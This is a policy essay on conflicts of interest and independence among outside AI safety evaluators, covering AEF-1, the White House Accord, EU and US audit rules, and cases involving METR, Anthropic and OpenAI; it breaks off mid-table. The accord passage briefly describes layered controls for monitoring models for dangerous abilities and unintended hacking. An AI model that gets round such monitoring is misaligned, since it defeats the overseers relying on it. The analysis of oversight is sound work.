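Clause 2.4 applies to each evaluation separately: "The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." More specific questions follow, including 2.4(3) on shares and 2.4(5) on employment. The general sentence is much broader than these questions, and most of the dispute with Bak-Coleman is about whether evaluators will disclose potential conflicts that the sentence covers but no question mentions.

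### Who checks the checklist

AEF-1 ends with a checklist of questions based on these clauses. The evaluator answers them itself and publishes the answers with its report. METR did this for its *Frontier Risk Report* and again for its November assessment of Anthropic.

One of METR's answers on the November checklist was correct but could mislead. METR had disclosed that one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. The checklist item covers only whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so METR answered "No", since the evaluator did not yet work for Anthropic. A reader who saw only that answer, and not the full disclosures, would not have learned about the job talks.

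No outside body seems to be responsible for verifying the answers. The Forum wrote in September that conditions like those in AEF-1 should be increasingly "standardized, codified, and enforced", and cited early adoption at Transluce, METR and SecureBio. Staff of all three organisations helped to write the standard, so their adoption is weak evidence of wider support.

The European Union's food safety authority, EFSA, does much more to check its scientific experts' declarations. Its scientific units assess each declaration, and a separate legal and assurance department then validates it. Twice a year, EFSA checks whether a sample of the declarations is true. It also publishes the declarations, so outsiders can look for mistakes.

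Similar checks on AI evaluators would take fairly little work. Unlike Gujarat's backchecks, they would require no measurements, and a checker can often find out in a few minutes where somebody used to work. Bak-Coleman, an outsider, found several undisclosed ties using public web pages. Shareholdings and contracts are harder to check. Adan and colleagues, whose study used AEF-1 as a standard, could not see the contracts and had to infer independence from what they could observe.

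In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a body that would accredit evaluators and provide funding. Such a body could check evaluators' answers and withdraw accreditation from any that answered falsely. This would give evaluators a stronger reason to be thorough than a form they complete and publish themselves.

### The September letter

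The Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 is stricter than AEF-1 in some ways, but it covers only embedded evaluators. The signatories include a Nobel laureate in physics, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and the heads of several evaluators. All signed in a personal capacity, so their organisations have not promised to follow it.

The letter's first condition is about independence. According to the AI Evaluator Forum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluation organisations, or have "other significant commercial business" with them. The organisations should also refuse "any form of payment or other reward" that depends on their findings.

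The word "other" allows a developer to pay for the evaluation itself. The worry is about the evaluator's other income from the developer. An evaluator could charge a modest flat fee for testing a model and earn ten times as much by selling the same company software. No payment would depend on the findings, but the evaluator would still have a lot to lose by offending the company.

On the day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator. The two companies do so much other business with each other that it is hard to see how the arrangement could meet this condition. Accenture might reply that its business with Anthropic is not "significant" for a company of its size. The letter gives no threshold. A useful one could be a share of the evaluator's revenue, with a separate figure for the division that does the testing.

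The letter also says that developers should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, and that evaluators need legal protection and funding that will continue after a bad report. AI companies would have to agree to some of this, and the Forum cannot make them. It calls for enforcement but does not say who should do it.

### Recent jobs and pending offers

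Bak-Coleman's first objection is to the word "simultaneously" in the employment question. An evaluator can truthfully answer "No" even if a staff member left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it, or has a job offer from it.

Academic journals routinely ask authors about past competing interests. Bak-Coleman notes that PNAS, for example, counts those from the 48 months before submission. EFSA goes beyond disclosure and applies two-year cooling-off periods to experts with certain interests.

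The general duty in clause 2.4 ought to cover all of these ties, and it worked for the job talks at Anthropic. It did not work for the METR economist who had come from OpenAI and contributed to the *Frontier Risk Report*. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his move. METR had welcomed him as "most recently a data scientist at OpenAI" in its autumn 2025 progress report, a newsletter for donors, but few readers of the risk report would think to look there. The former OpenAI consultant who co-wrote Transluce's mental health evaluation is a similar case.

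This gap is real, and it is the easiest to close. The question could cover employment, consulting, offers and job discussions over the past four years. Nothing suggests that either person slanted a finding, and a former employee may be harsher on a company than a stranger would be, but readers should still be able to weigh the tie. A two-year ban like EFSA's would have a much bigger drawback, because it would exclude many of the people who know how a developer works.

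### Control by a competitor

Clause 2.2 forbids control by the "system provider" but does not mention the provider's rivals. An evaluator that is 60% owned by one developer could therefore publish a damning report on that developer's main competitor and still satisfy clause 2.2, though it would have to disclose the shareholding under clause 2.4(3).

Two American heart associations are more careful about ties to competitors when they write treatment guidelines. Bak-Coleman quotes their rule that a tie to a company is relevant if the company makes a product that "competes for use with a product addressed in the document". Panel members with a relevant tie may join the debate but may not vote on the advice concerned.

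Disclosure covers part of this gap by telling readers about the shares, but the evaluator can still present the work as meeting a standard for independence. The omission looks like an oversight, because AEF-1's employment question includes "direct competitors". Adding those words to clause 2.2 would fix it. The September letter already avoids the problem for embedded evaluators, since it excludes ownership or governance by any frontier AI company.

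Neither version would exclude Goodfire from its work at OpenAI just because Anthropic invested in it. A small stake may give an investor no control, and Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would have Goodfire disclose them, which seems about right for a minority stake. The heart associations' approach would go a little further and keep people with a financial interest in a competitor from deciding the conclusions.

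### Family and friends

The questions about equity appear to cover shares that a spouse, equivalent partner or dependant holds directly, but they do not cover much more. In Bak-Coleman's satirical example, a founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an organisation that evaluates the company. No specific question in the checklist would reveal the gift.

Relatives' jobs seem the more important omission, because the employment question covers only evaluation staff. An evaluator whose wife ran the developer's safety team but owned none of its shares could answer "No". The same would be true if she sat on the developer's board.

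The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, recognises that personal relationships and rivalries can create conflicts of interest. But its standard disclosure form asks mostly about money, which suggests that the other conflicts are hard to ask about. Whether someone has a friend at a company, for example, is much less clear-cut than whether their spouse works there.

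AEF-1's general duty covers a spouse's job, and arguably a close friendship. METR's disclosure of its staff's social ties shows that an evaluator can report such relationships without being specifically asked, but also how vague the result can be. A precise question would close the gap for relatives and partners. For friends, a longer checklist would probably help less than keeping the evaluator's staff away from the part of the company where their friends work. The evaluator could then report that it had done so.

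### The hope of future access

An evaluator may go easy on a developer because it wants to work with that developer again. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this, and he is largely right, because it can happen without the developer exercising "organizational or financial control" or making a threat.

A ban on payment for favourable findings doesn't remove the incentive to produce them either. Suppose an evaluator receives a flat $500,000 whatever it concludes, and expects another $500,000 if the developer invites it back. It thinks the chance of that is 80% after a favourable report and 40% after a harsh one. The favourable report is then worth $200,000 more on average, although no contract links the money to the findings. The same reasoning applies to an evaluator that wants access rather than money.

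Medicine is a less helpful comparison here than Bak-Coleman's others. The medical editors' committee tells authors to avoid agreements that let a sponsor interfere with their access to a study's data or their freedom to publish the study. This protects the current study but does little about the common case of a professor who hopes the same drug company will fund the next one.

Disclosure is also a poor remedy, since nearly every evaluator would have to give the same answer. It would be more useful to disclose the terms of the relationship, such as when the current agreement ends, who decides whether to renew it, and whether the developer can cancel early. A developer that had committed to three years of access would have less influence over a report in the first year.

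The September letter's protections against retaliation cover lawsuits and lost funding but do not include a guaranteed return invitation. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators to reduce familiarity and the risk of capture over repeated engagements. Rotation also removes the hope of renewal if evaluators know from the start that they will have to leave. However, a new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from scratch, and for some risks there may be nobody competent to take over.

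This gap is the most serious of the five because it affects even an evaluator that owns no shares in the company, takes no fees from it and has no friends there. It would be unfair to blame the gap mainly on AEF-1's drafting, because no wording can make a developer invite back an evaluator it dislikes unless somebody has the power to enforce it.

### Donors' stakes

Bak-Coleman's last objection is that an evaluator's donors can own undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1's questions about equity concern the evaluator and its people. A foundation whose main donor has billions invested in Anthropic could fund an evaluation of Anthropic, and no specific question would reveal the investment.

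Rules in medicine and publishing mostly cover only the organisation that provides the money. An author who reports a grant from a charity doesn't usually have to investigate the portfolios of the charity's donors. EFSA usefully takes the scale of funding into account, applying a two-year cooling-off period if private funding in the relevant area exceeds 25% of the research funds that an expert managed over the previous two years.

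As a rough comparison, the share of Transluce's revenue donated by Anthropic's employees would exceed the 25% limit if it counted as company money, though treating it that way would be too harsh. The 25% figure is somewhat arbitrary, but it does separate funding that an organisation could replace from funding it could not easily do without.

The general duty would cover a donor's stake that the evaluator knew about and considered relevant, but the evaluator may not know about a stake, especially when the money comes through a pooled fund. AEF-1 could require evaluators to name every donor who provides more than, say, 10% of their income, and to ask those donors whether they hold large investments in the company under evaluation or its competitors. Tracing every small gift to its source would take a lot of effort and give readers very little information.

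### The Forum's answer

Bak-Coleman reports no answer from the Forum to these objections beyond the original suggestion that he read AEF-1. The Forum partly anticipated them in the September letter, where it described its list of conditions as incomplete and wrote that "far more work will be necessary". The word "minimum" in the title of AEF-1 is a similar admission.

He also complains that AEF-1 takes about 19 pages to cover what the medical editors' committee covers in one, and that nearly all of its 39 references are about AI, with about a third of them to the authors' own work. The complaint about length is weak, because AEF-1 deals with access and transparency as well as conflicts of interest. The complaint about narrow sources is fairer, because journals have asked about past employment for years, and anyone who had borrowed their forms would have asked about it too.

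### Whether disclosure works

Most of these repairs would add disclosure, which medicine tends to treat as one of the later steps. AAFP's *ACCME Standards Transition Checklist*, which American family doctors use when they organise professional education, starts by excluding owners and employees of companies that sell healthcare products, with some exceptions. Organisers then identify and mitigate other relevant financial ties and disclose them to the audience. AEF-1 relies much more on disclosure than this process does.

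An experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives some reason to worry about that. They asked 147 students to act as either estimators or advisers. The estimators saw six jars of coins briefly and from a distance, guessed how much money was in each, and earned more for accurate guesses. The advisers could study the jars up close and then sent the estimators their suggestions.

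Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. The others earned more when the guess was high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. In half of the pairs in this second group, the estimator knew how the adviser was paid (disclosure). The averages, to the nearest dollar, were as follows.

| How the adviser earned more | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess |
|---|---|---|
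| Accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical. They guessed about $6 below the advice when they knew about the conflict and about $3 below when they did not. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, which more than cancelled out the extra caution. Advisers earned the most, and estimators the least, when the conflict was disclosed.

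Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the estimators to discount their advice, and they may have felt freer to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned. The second reason is more troubling for AI evaluation, since an evaluator who has disclosed every tie might sincerely feel that any remaining bias is now the reader's responsibility.

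The experiment does not prove that disclosure makes AI evaluations worse. The advisers were students who would probably never deal with those estimators again, whereas evaluators publish under their own names and need people to believe their next report. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure worked better when the recipient could punish a biased adviser. A biased report can also damage an AI evaluator's reputation, but only if somebody can tell that it was biased.

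Readers are not very good at using funding disclosures. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The 269 who replied were much less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had funded the trial than if the government had, and this held for rigorous trials as well as poor ones.

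Expert reviewers at a medical journal may have made the opposite mistake. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), John, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly showed some reviewers the authors' disclosures. Across 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts, the disclosures made almost no difference to the ratings, even for papers whose authors had conflicts.

It is not obvious what either group should have done. Estimates of how much commercial funding skews drug trials vary widely, and nobody has an estimate for AI evaluations. A reader who learns that an evaluator was discussing a job with the developer can therefore only guess how much to discount the findings.

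Disclosure may do more good before an evaluation begins. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it, because they could then report having none. The wording of a checklist therefore matters. If AEF-1 had included a question about job discussions, METR would have had to publish a "Yes" in November or give the work to someone else.

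## What laws and the White House Accord require of outside auditors

AEF-1 binds only the evaluators that adopt it. Developers have made their own promise to the US government, and several legislatures have begun to write rules for AI auditors. These texts differ considerably in what they mean by "independent", and the most prominent one does not define the term.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of control at each company. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor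 or evaluator checks the monitoring again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duty, though it leaves open the possibility of later legislation. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force added dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

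- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so the board committees may well meet before any auditor has reported.

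The companies are to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, which is an awkward order. The standards are also internal, so each company can apparently write its own, and a company that sets undemanding ones can get a clean audit more easily. For example, a company that plans to review 1 in 100 of the alerts from its monitoring system, and does so, has a control that works as intended, while a company that reviews 95% of its alerts does not if it planned to review them all.

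Under the White House Accord, companies are to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether their controls are "operating as intended" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). In December, the White House said companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The omission of "independent" may be only shorthand, since the accord itself has not changed, but the job also sounds different. Checking a company's controls is an audit of the company, while monitoring model safety could mean testing its models.

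Neither the clause nor the December commitments give anyone outside the company a say in choosing the auditor or require anyone to publish the results. A company could hire a firm that gets half its income from that company and send the report only to a board committee without breaking its promise.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected in November that the accord does not settle who qualifies to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One of her examples is a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then gives a favourable opinion of them.

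Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, as her article discloses. Some of her remedies would help firms like hers. She wants minimum qualifications, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation, which an established audit firm can manage more easily than a research group such as Apollo. She concedes that technical evaluators understand how models behave, and that neither they nor auditors are automatically qualified to assess everything. Her main objection is correct regardless of her commercial interest, and anyone can check it against the clause.

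### Four definitions of independence

Other rules do define independence, and the American rules on financial audit are the most detailed. The SEC's Rule 2-01 starts with whether the auditor appears independent and lists four warning signs: the auditor shares or opposes the client's interests, checks its own work, acts as the client's management, or acts as its advocate. The rule also bars the audit firm, the people who work on the audit, and their spouses and dependants from owning shares in the client. The firm may not go into business with the client or take a fee that depends on its findings.

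Congress added limits in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after Enron collapsed. An auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial software, value its assets or sell it several other services. The audit firm must replace the partner in charge after five years, but the client can keep the firm. A firm also cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

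The Act also gave the job of hiring, paying and supervising the auditor to a committee of directors who take no other fees from the company. Under the White House Accord, such a committee receives the auditor's reports. Letting it choose the auditor as well would place almost no burden on the companies and would at least take the choice away from the managers whose work is being examined.

American companies take these rules seriously because listed companies must file audited accounts, and the SEC does not accept an audit from a firm that fails the test.

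Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly audit once the European Commission has designated them. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to for the next 12. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or take a fee that depends on the result.

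The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. It must then publish the report. It may cut confidential or security-sensitive passages from the public version, but it must send regulators the full text and its reasons for the cuts. Under that last rule, a regulator could have read METR's full November assessment and judged whether Anthropic's cuts were justified.

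The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the only one of the four written for frontier models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models. An evaluator's finances, operations and management must be independent of the developer, and the developer must not control its conclusions. The evaluator also needs expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate security. The developer picks the evaluator but has to explain the choice to the EU's AI Office. After release, the developer must give suitable evaluators free access to the model and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules and publish what they find.

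The code has two large exceptions. A developer does not need an outside evaluator if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call that stays open for 20 business days can count as a search. The second exception is realistic because there are few evaluators, but the developer sets the timetable and the terms, which gives it some influence over whether anyone suitable applies.

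New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The city's rules, borrowing the SEC's language, require the auditor to be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". An auditor is disqualified if it has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or if, during the audit, it has a job with the vendor or employer or a significant financial interest in either. The rules don't limit how long an auditor can stay, and the audited company can choose and pay its auditor.

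Of these four sets of rules, only the EU code was designed for evaluations like those at Anthropic. Applying all four to Anthropic's two evaluators shows how much the definitions differ.

| Rule | Accenture | METR |
|---|---|---|
| US financial audit | Probably fails, because it is investing jointly with Anthropic | Breaks none of the specific bans, but its staff's social ties might fail the test of appearance |
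| Digital Services Act | Passes, unless it recently sold Anthropic related services | Passes, if its earlier work for Anthropic counts as auditing |
| EU code of practice | Probably passes, since it could survive without Anthropic | Arguable, since it relies on Anthropic for access |
| New York City's hiring law | Fails, because it uses Claude and helps clients adopt it | Fails on a literal reading, because it uses Claude in its own work |

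New York's rule works for hiring software because an auditor can easily avoid using a vendor's product. It would be far too strict for general-purpose models, which most possible evaluators use every day. The financial audit rules focus on commercial ties, so they would be strict for Accenture and fairly lenient for METR. They are less useful for addressing evaluators' dependence on developers for access, since a company that must file audited accounts can't refuse to be audited.

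None of the four sets of rules specifically mentions job talks, such as those between one of METR's evaluators and Anthropic. A separate professional code for American accountants requires anyone on an audit team who discusses a job with the client to tell the firm at once and leave the audit until the talks are over. Evaluators could adopt the same rule immediately, though they would occasionally have to replace one person.

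### What binds frontier developers today

No US federal law requires a frontier developer to let an outsider audit its safety. The SEC's rules on auditor independence cover listed developers such as Alphabet and Meta, but only for audits of their accounts. When Anthropic sells shares to the public, the firm that checks its revenue will have to meet a much stricter test of independence than the organisations that check whether its models are dangerous.

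The Digital Services Act binds Google and Meta as owners of platforms such as YouTube and Instagram. Its audits cover how those services handle their legal duties, not whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. New York's law binds employers. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the law was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

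The EU code comes closest to requiring outside evaluations. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. Developers may sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, which commits them to using independent evaluators, with exceptions, and allows a regulator to ask about that commitment. Meta refused to sign when the code came out, so it has to show compliance some other way, which could include an outside evaluation but does not have to.

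California has gone furthest among American states in regulating the auditors themselves. A law of 2025, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but not to use any. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws:

- SB 813 creates an official status for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues explain that an organisation has to show the state's Government Operations Agency its "expertise, independence, and documented methods", and needs the designation by 2028. No developer has to commission an evaluation from one.
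- AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. The register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

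California will therefore have approved auditors before anyone is required to hire them. Designation could still help buyers and insurers identify serious evaluators, and legislators could later require audits without first having to create the profession. But until audits are required, a developer that dislikes the state's standards can avoid designated organisations.

Which audits count as "covered" will also matter. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. An evaluator that checked whether Anthropic was following its framework might need to register, while one that measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research might not, even if the same people did both evaluations.

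Under an earlier, more ambitious draft of SB 813, a commission would have written two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and a higher one for safety, and drawn up procedures for suspending auditors, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, sponsored the bill, according to Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. The concern is reasonable, since an evaluator that works with developers across the country could soon need several licences with different definitions of independence.

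Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to buy an independent audit of their catastrophic risk assessments every year from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues also describe smaller steps in Connecticut, where a pilot lets the state select up to five verification organisations, and in Virginia, which is studying whether to have such organisations.

In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would have required an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Many of these state and federal texts acknowledge that there is not yet an agreed way to assess AI systems or the organisations that evaluate them, and rely instead on existing guidance.

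### Companies pay but do not choose

A definition of independence can exclude auditors who own shares in the client, but it can't stop an auditor from hoping for another contract. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that companies, rather than taxpayers, pay into a fund, and that an intermediary choose qualified evaluators and pay them from it. A central pool paid the auditors in the Gujarat experiment in much the same way.

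Funding the audits is the easier part. Brundage and colleagues' rough price range for their lightest grade of audit tops out at $600,000. At that price, two audits a year for each of six developers would cost $7.2 million in total, which is very little for companies of this size, although deeper audits would cost far more. There is also a precedent for collecting the money. Listed American companies must pay a fee, proportional to their market value, to fund the board that inspects their auditors, and they can't withhold it when an inspection goes badly.

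Even after Enron, Congress let audited companies keep choosing their auditors, but it gave the choice to their independent directors and set up a body to inspect auditors. Central assignment of AI evaluators would go further than American financial regulation ever has, so its supporters can't defend it just by citing accountancy as a precedent.

It would also give the intermediary a great deal of power. Six companies that can no longer pick their evaluators would have a strong reason to lobby the intermediary, and with so few companies paying, each would be hard to ignore. If the companies could vote on the fund's budget, they could underfund it. If the intermediary had firm views about which risks matter, it could send all the work to groups that shared them. Kalkar and colleagues worry about both ideological and industry capture, and would have lawmakers decide which risks need outside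 verification so that evaluators do not define their own work.

All four people who wrote the proposal are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two of them, including Chowdhury, are also affiliated with Chowdhury's evaluation company. They also argue that verification should extend beyond frontier developers to ordinary companies that use AI, which would create a much larger market for it. This is reasonable, since the same model can be harmless for drafting emails and risky for screening job applicants, but the four have an interest in that larger market.

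A less demanding version would let the developer choose its auditor but limit how it uses that choice. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A standard contract might, for instance, require a developer to announce every evaluation it commissions and explain publicly why it dropped an evaluator. The developer could still choose a lenient evaluator the first time, but quietly replacing a strict one would be harder.

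### Shares, rotation and licences

Another proposal would bar lead auditors from holding equity in the company they audit. The SEC's rule is broader and covers the whole audit team and their immediate families. The narrower rule makes some sense for AI, because a specialist who owns shares could still help design a test as long as someone who owns none interpreted the results. Anthropic already applies a stricter rule, which bars its own evaluators from owning its shares.

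The burden falls mainly on former employees of private developers, who can't readily sell their shares. A person with $3 million in such shares would have to give them away, wait for the company to go public, or leave the work to others. A blind trust would not help much, since the owner would still know what was in it. The problem should shrink as developers go public.

Brundage and colleagues also want mandatory disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. The cooling-off period for auditors joining a developer seems more valuable, because it weakens their hope of a job there while they are conducting the audit.

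Rotation rules limit how long an evaluator and a developer can work together, so that they don't become too familiar. The existing rules would do little in AI. An evaluator that started at Anthropic in 2026 could stay until 2036 under the Digital Services Act, and its lead assessor could stay until 2031 under Sarbanes-Oxley. METR found in its assessment that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so a useful limit would probably be two or three years.

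Shorter terms waste more time. If a new evaluator needs two months to learn a developer's systems, that takes up about 6% of a three-year term and 17% of a one-year term. Rotation also means that an evaluator moving from Anthropic to OpenAI would bring detailed knowledge of how a direct competitor trains its models, a problem that matters less in accounting. Developers would respond by showing evaluators less, and the loss of access could easily outweigh the gain in independence. Changing the lead assessor while keeping the organisation, as American accounting firms do with partners, would avoid most of these problems, but only for evaluators with enough senior staff.

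Licensing would let a public body exclude evaluators that break the rules. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme with different tiers and specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's status. The power to revoke is essential because a licence that nobody ever loses would mainly serve as advertising, and developers would cite it as HireVue cited Cathy O'Neil's name.

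Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, would set up accreditation first. Buyers "can't really tell who's legitimate", he said in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argued in the same article that auditors paid by their clients will always look less than impartial, so an accreditor has to oversee them. Both men work for firms that would probably qualify for accreditation. A costly licence would also keep out small or new evaluators, including university groups that do one good study every two years. And an accreditor can enforce only the standards that exist, while Brown called the field "the Wild West" because nobody has settled what counts as sufficient testing.

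Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a licensed evaluator's finding should apply to a named version of a system in a stated use, and should not automatically extend to the next version or to the developer's brand. Under that rule, HireVue could not have turned a finding about one early-career assessment into a headline about its algorithms in general.

### The small pool of experts

The main argument against strict independence rules is that they would disqualify many of the people who can do the work. Chowdhury told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is currently "nearly impossible" because the field is not fully built. Fathom adds that many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies they might have to evaluate. A report from an evaluator with no ties to the industry has no value if the evaluator doesn't know how to test a model.

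The number of people a rule excludes depends heavily on whether it covers ties to competitors. Suppose 60 people in the world can lead a test for biological risk, and 36 of them own shares in a frontier developer or recently worked for one, with six people tied to each of six developers. A rule that covers only ties to the audited company excludes six people from each audit and leaves 54. A rule that also covers competitors excludes all 36 and leaves 24 to audit every developer. The wider rule closes the gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1's clause on control, but applying it to individuals' past jobs could more than halve the number of people available to lead the test.

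The shortage of experts is a much weaker argument against some rules than others. Barring joint ventures between a developer and its evaluator excludes a few firms and hardly any individuals. Requiring people to stop work on an assessment while they discuss a job with the developer removes them for weeks. Neither rule requires more experts, so the shortage is no reason to delay them. But central assignment and frequent rotation require several competent groups for each kind of risk, and introducing them now could make tests worse.

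The pool of evaluators can also grow. Few people train for work that depends on a developer's invitation, but a yearly audit required by law would make the work steadier. The rules could tighten as more people arrive, if the law sets the dates in advance. Otherwise, the shortage could be used to justify the same exemptions for years. The first compulsory audits in Illinois are in 2028, which gives evaluators some time to prepare. Someone who leaves a developer this month could complete a one-year cooling-off period before then, but a two-year period would exclude them until December 2028.

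## How the cases compare and how to weigh a commissioned report

Until laws require safety audits and specify who may do them, readers have to judge for themselves how much a commissioned evaluation proves. The terms of the best-known AI cases differed widely.

| | HireVue and ORCAA | FrontierMath | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | HireVue | Epoch looked for funders and OpenAI agreed | Anthropic | OpenAI |
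| Who paid | HireVue, amount undisclosed | OpenAI, amount undisclosed | METR's donors, plus free tokens from Anthropic | No fee for Transluce or METR; undisclosed for Apollo and Goodfire |
| What the developer could keep from readers | Undisclosed | Its own role, and the problems | Any non-public information | Confidential or non-public information |
| What the public learned, and when | The auditor's name and a report that readers could not share, after the audit | OpenAI's support six weeks after the launch, its ownership and access a month later | The arrangement nine weeks into the work, the redactions alongside the findings | Many of the terms, in November 2026, around the start of the work |
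| Whether an unfavourable finding came out | Minor faults, in the report | Yes, a much lower score for o3 than OpenAI's own | Partly, a doubt about Anthropic's warning threshold | No findings yet |

Readers cannot judge these reports by payment alone. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch then used it to publish a score that embarrassed OpenAI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A reader who trusted only unpaid evaluators would accept METR's report despite the missing evidence and reject Epoch's score even though it was unfavorable to OpenAI.

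The cases differ more clearly in when the public learned the terms, and this has improved substantially. HireVue never disclosed its contract with ORCAA, whereas Transluce listed OpenAI's restrictions before its staff had started work. But OpenAI's assessors have not reported anything yet, so nobody can tell how those restrictions will work in practice.

Four cases are too few to support a general rule, and they are not typical. People know about them because critics took an interest. A poor audit of an obscure product may leave no public record.

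### One evaluator under different terms

METR's own reports allow a somewhat cleaner comparison, because the evaluator stays the same while the terms change.

METR (2025) made one material change to its review of OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss after OpenAI read the draft. METR had recommended that OpenAI set clearer criteria for its danger thresholds, and had described OpenAI's response by mentioning differences between the published paper and an earlier draft of it. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost a detail about how the company had acted on advice.

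METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol. This condition is worrying because a communications team's job is to protect the company's image.

Anthropic had even more power over a review that METR published on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. Two weeks later METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research, and Anthropic cut far more from it even though the terms were better.

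This is probably because METR had seen more. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight", so it probably contained little that Anthropic needed to hide. The November team had seen extensive internal data. Heavy redaction can therefore result from good access, and a report with no redactions may come from an evaluator who saw nothing sensitive.

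A developer's veto over publication is a problem even if it is never used, because evaluators who know about it may soften a draft before the developer reads it. Readers also see only the reviews that were published, so they can't tell from them how often a developer blocks one.

### How far a report should change a reader's mind

A reader can weigh a commissioned report using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose the reader is 70% confident that a safety claim is true. An independent evaluator would report favourably 90% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A dependent evaluator, which has something to lose by displeasing the developer, would report favourably 95% of the time if the claim is true and 70% if it is false.

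Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 700 would be true and 300 false. The independent evaluator would report favourably on 630 of the true claims and 60 of the false ones, so 630 of its 690 favourable reports, or 91%, would be correct. The dependent evaluator would report favourably on 665 true claims and 210 false ones, so only 76% of its favourable reports would be correct. The same method works for unfavourable reports.

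| Reader's confidence in the claim | Independent evaluator | Dependent evaluator |
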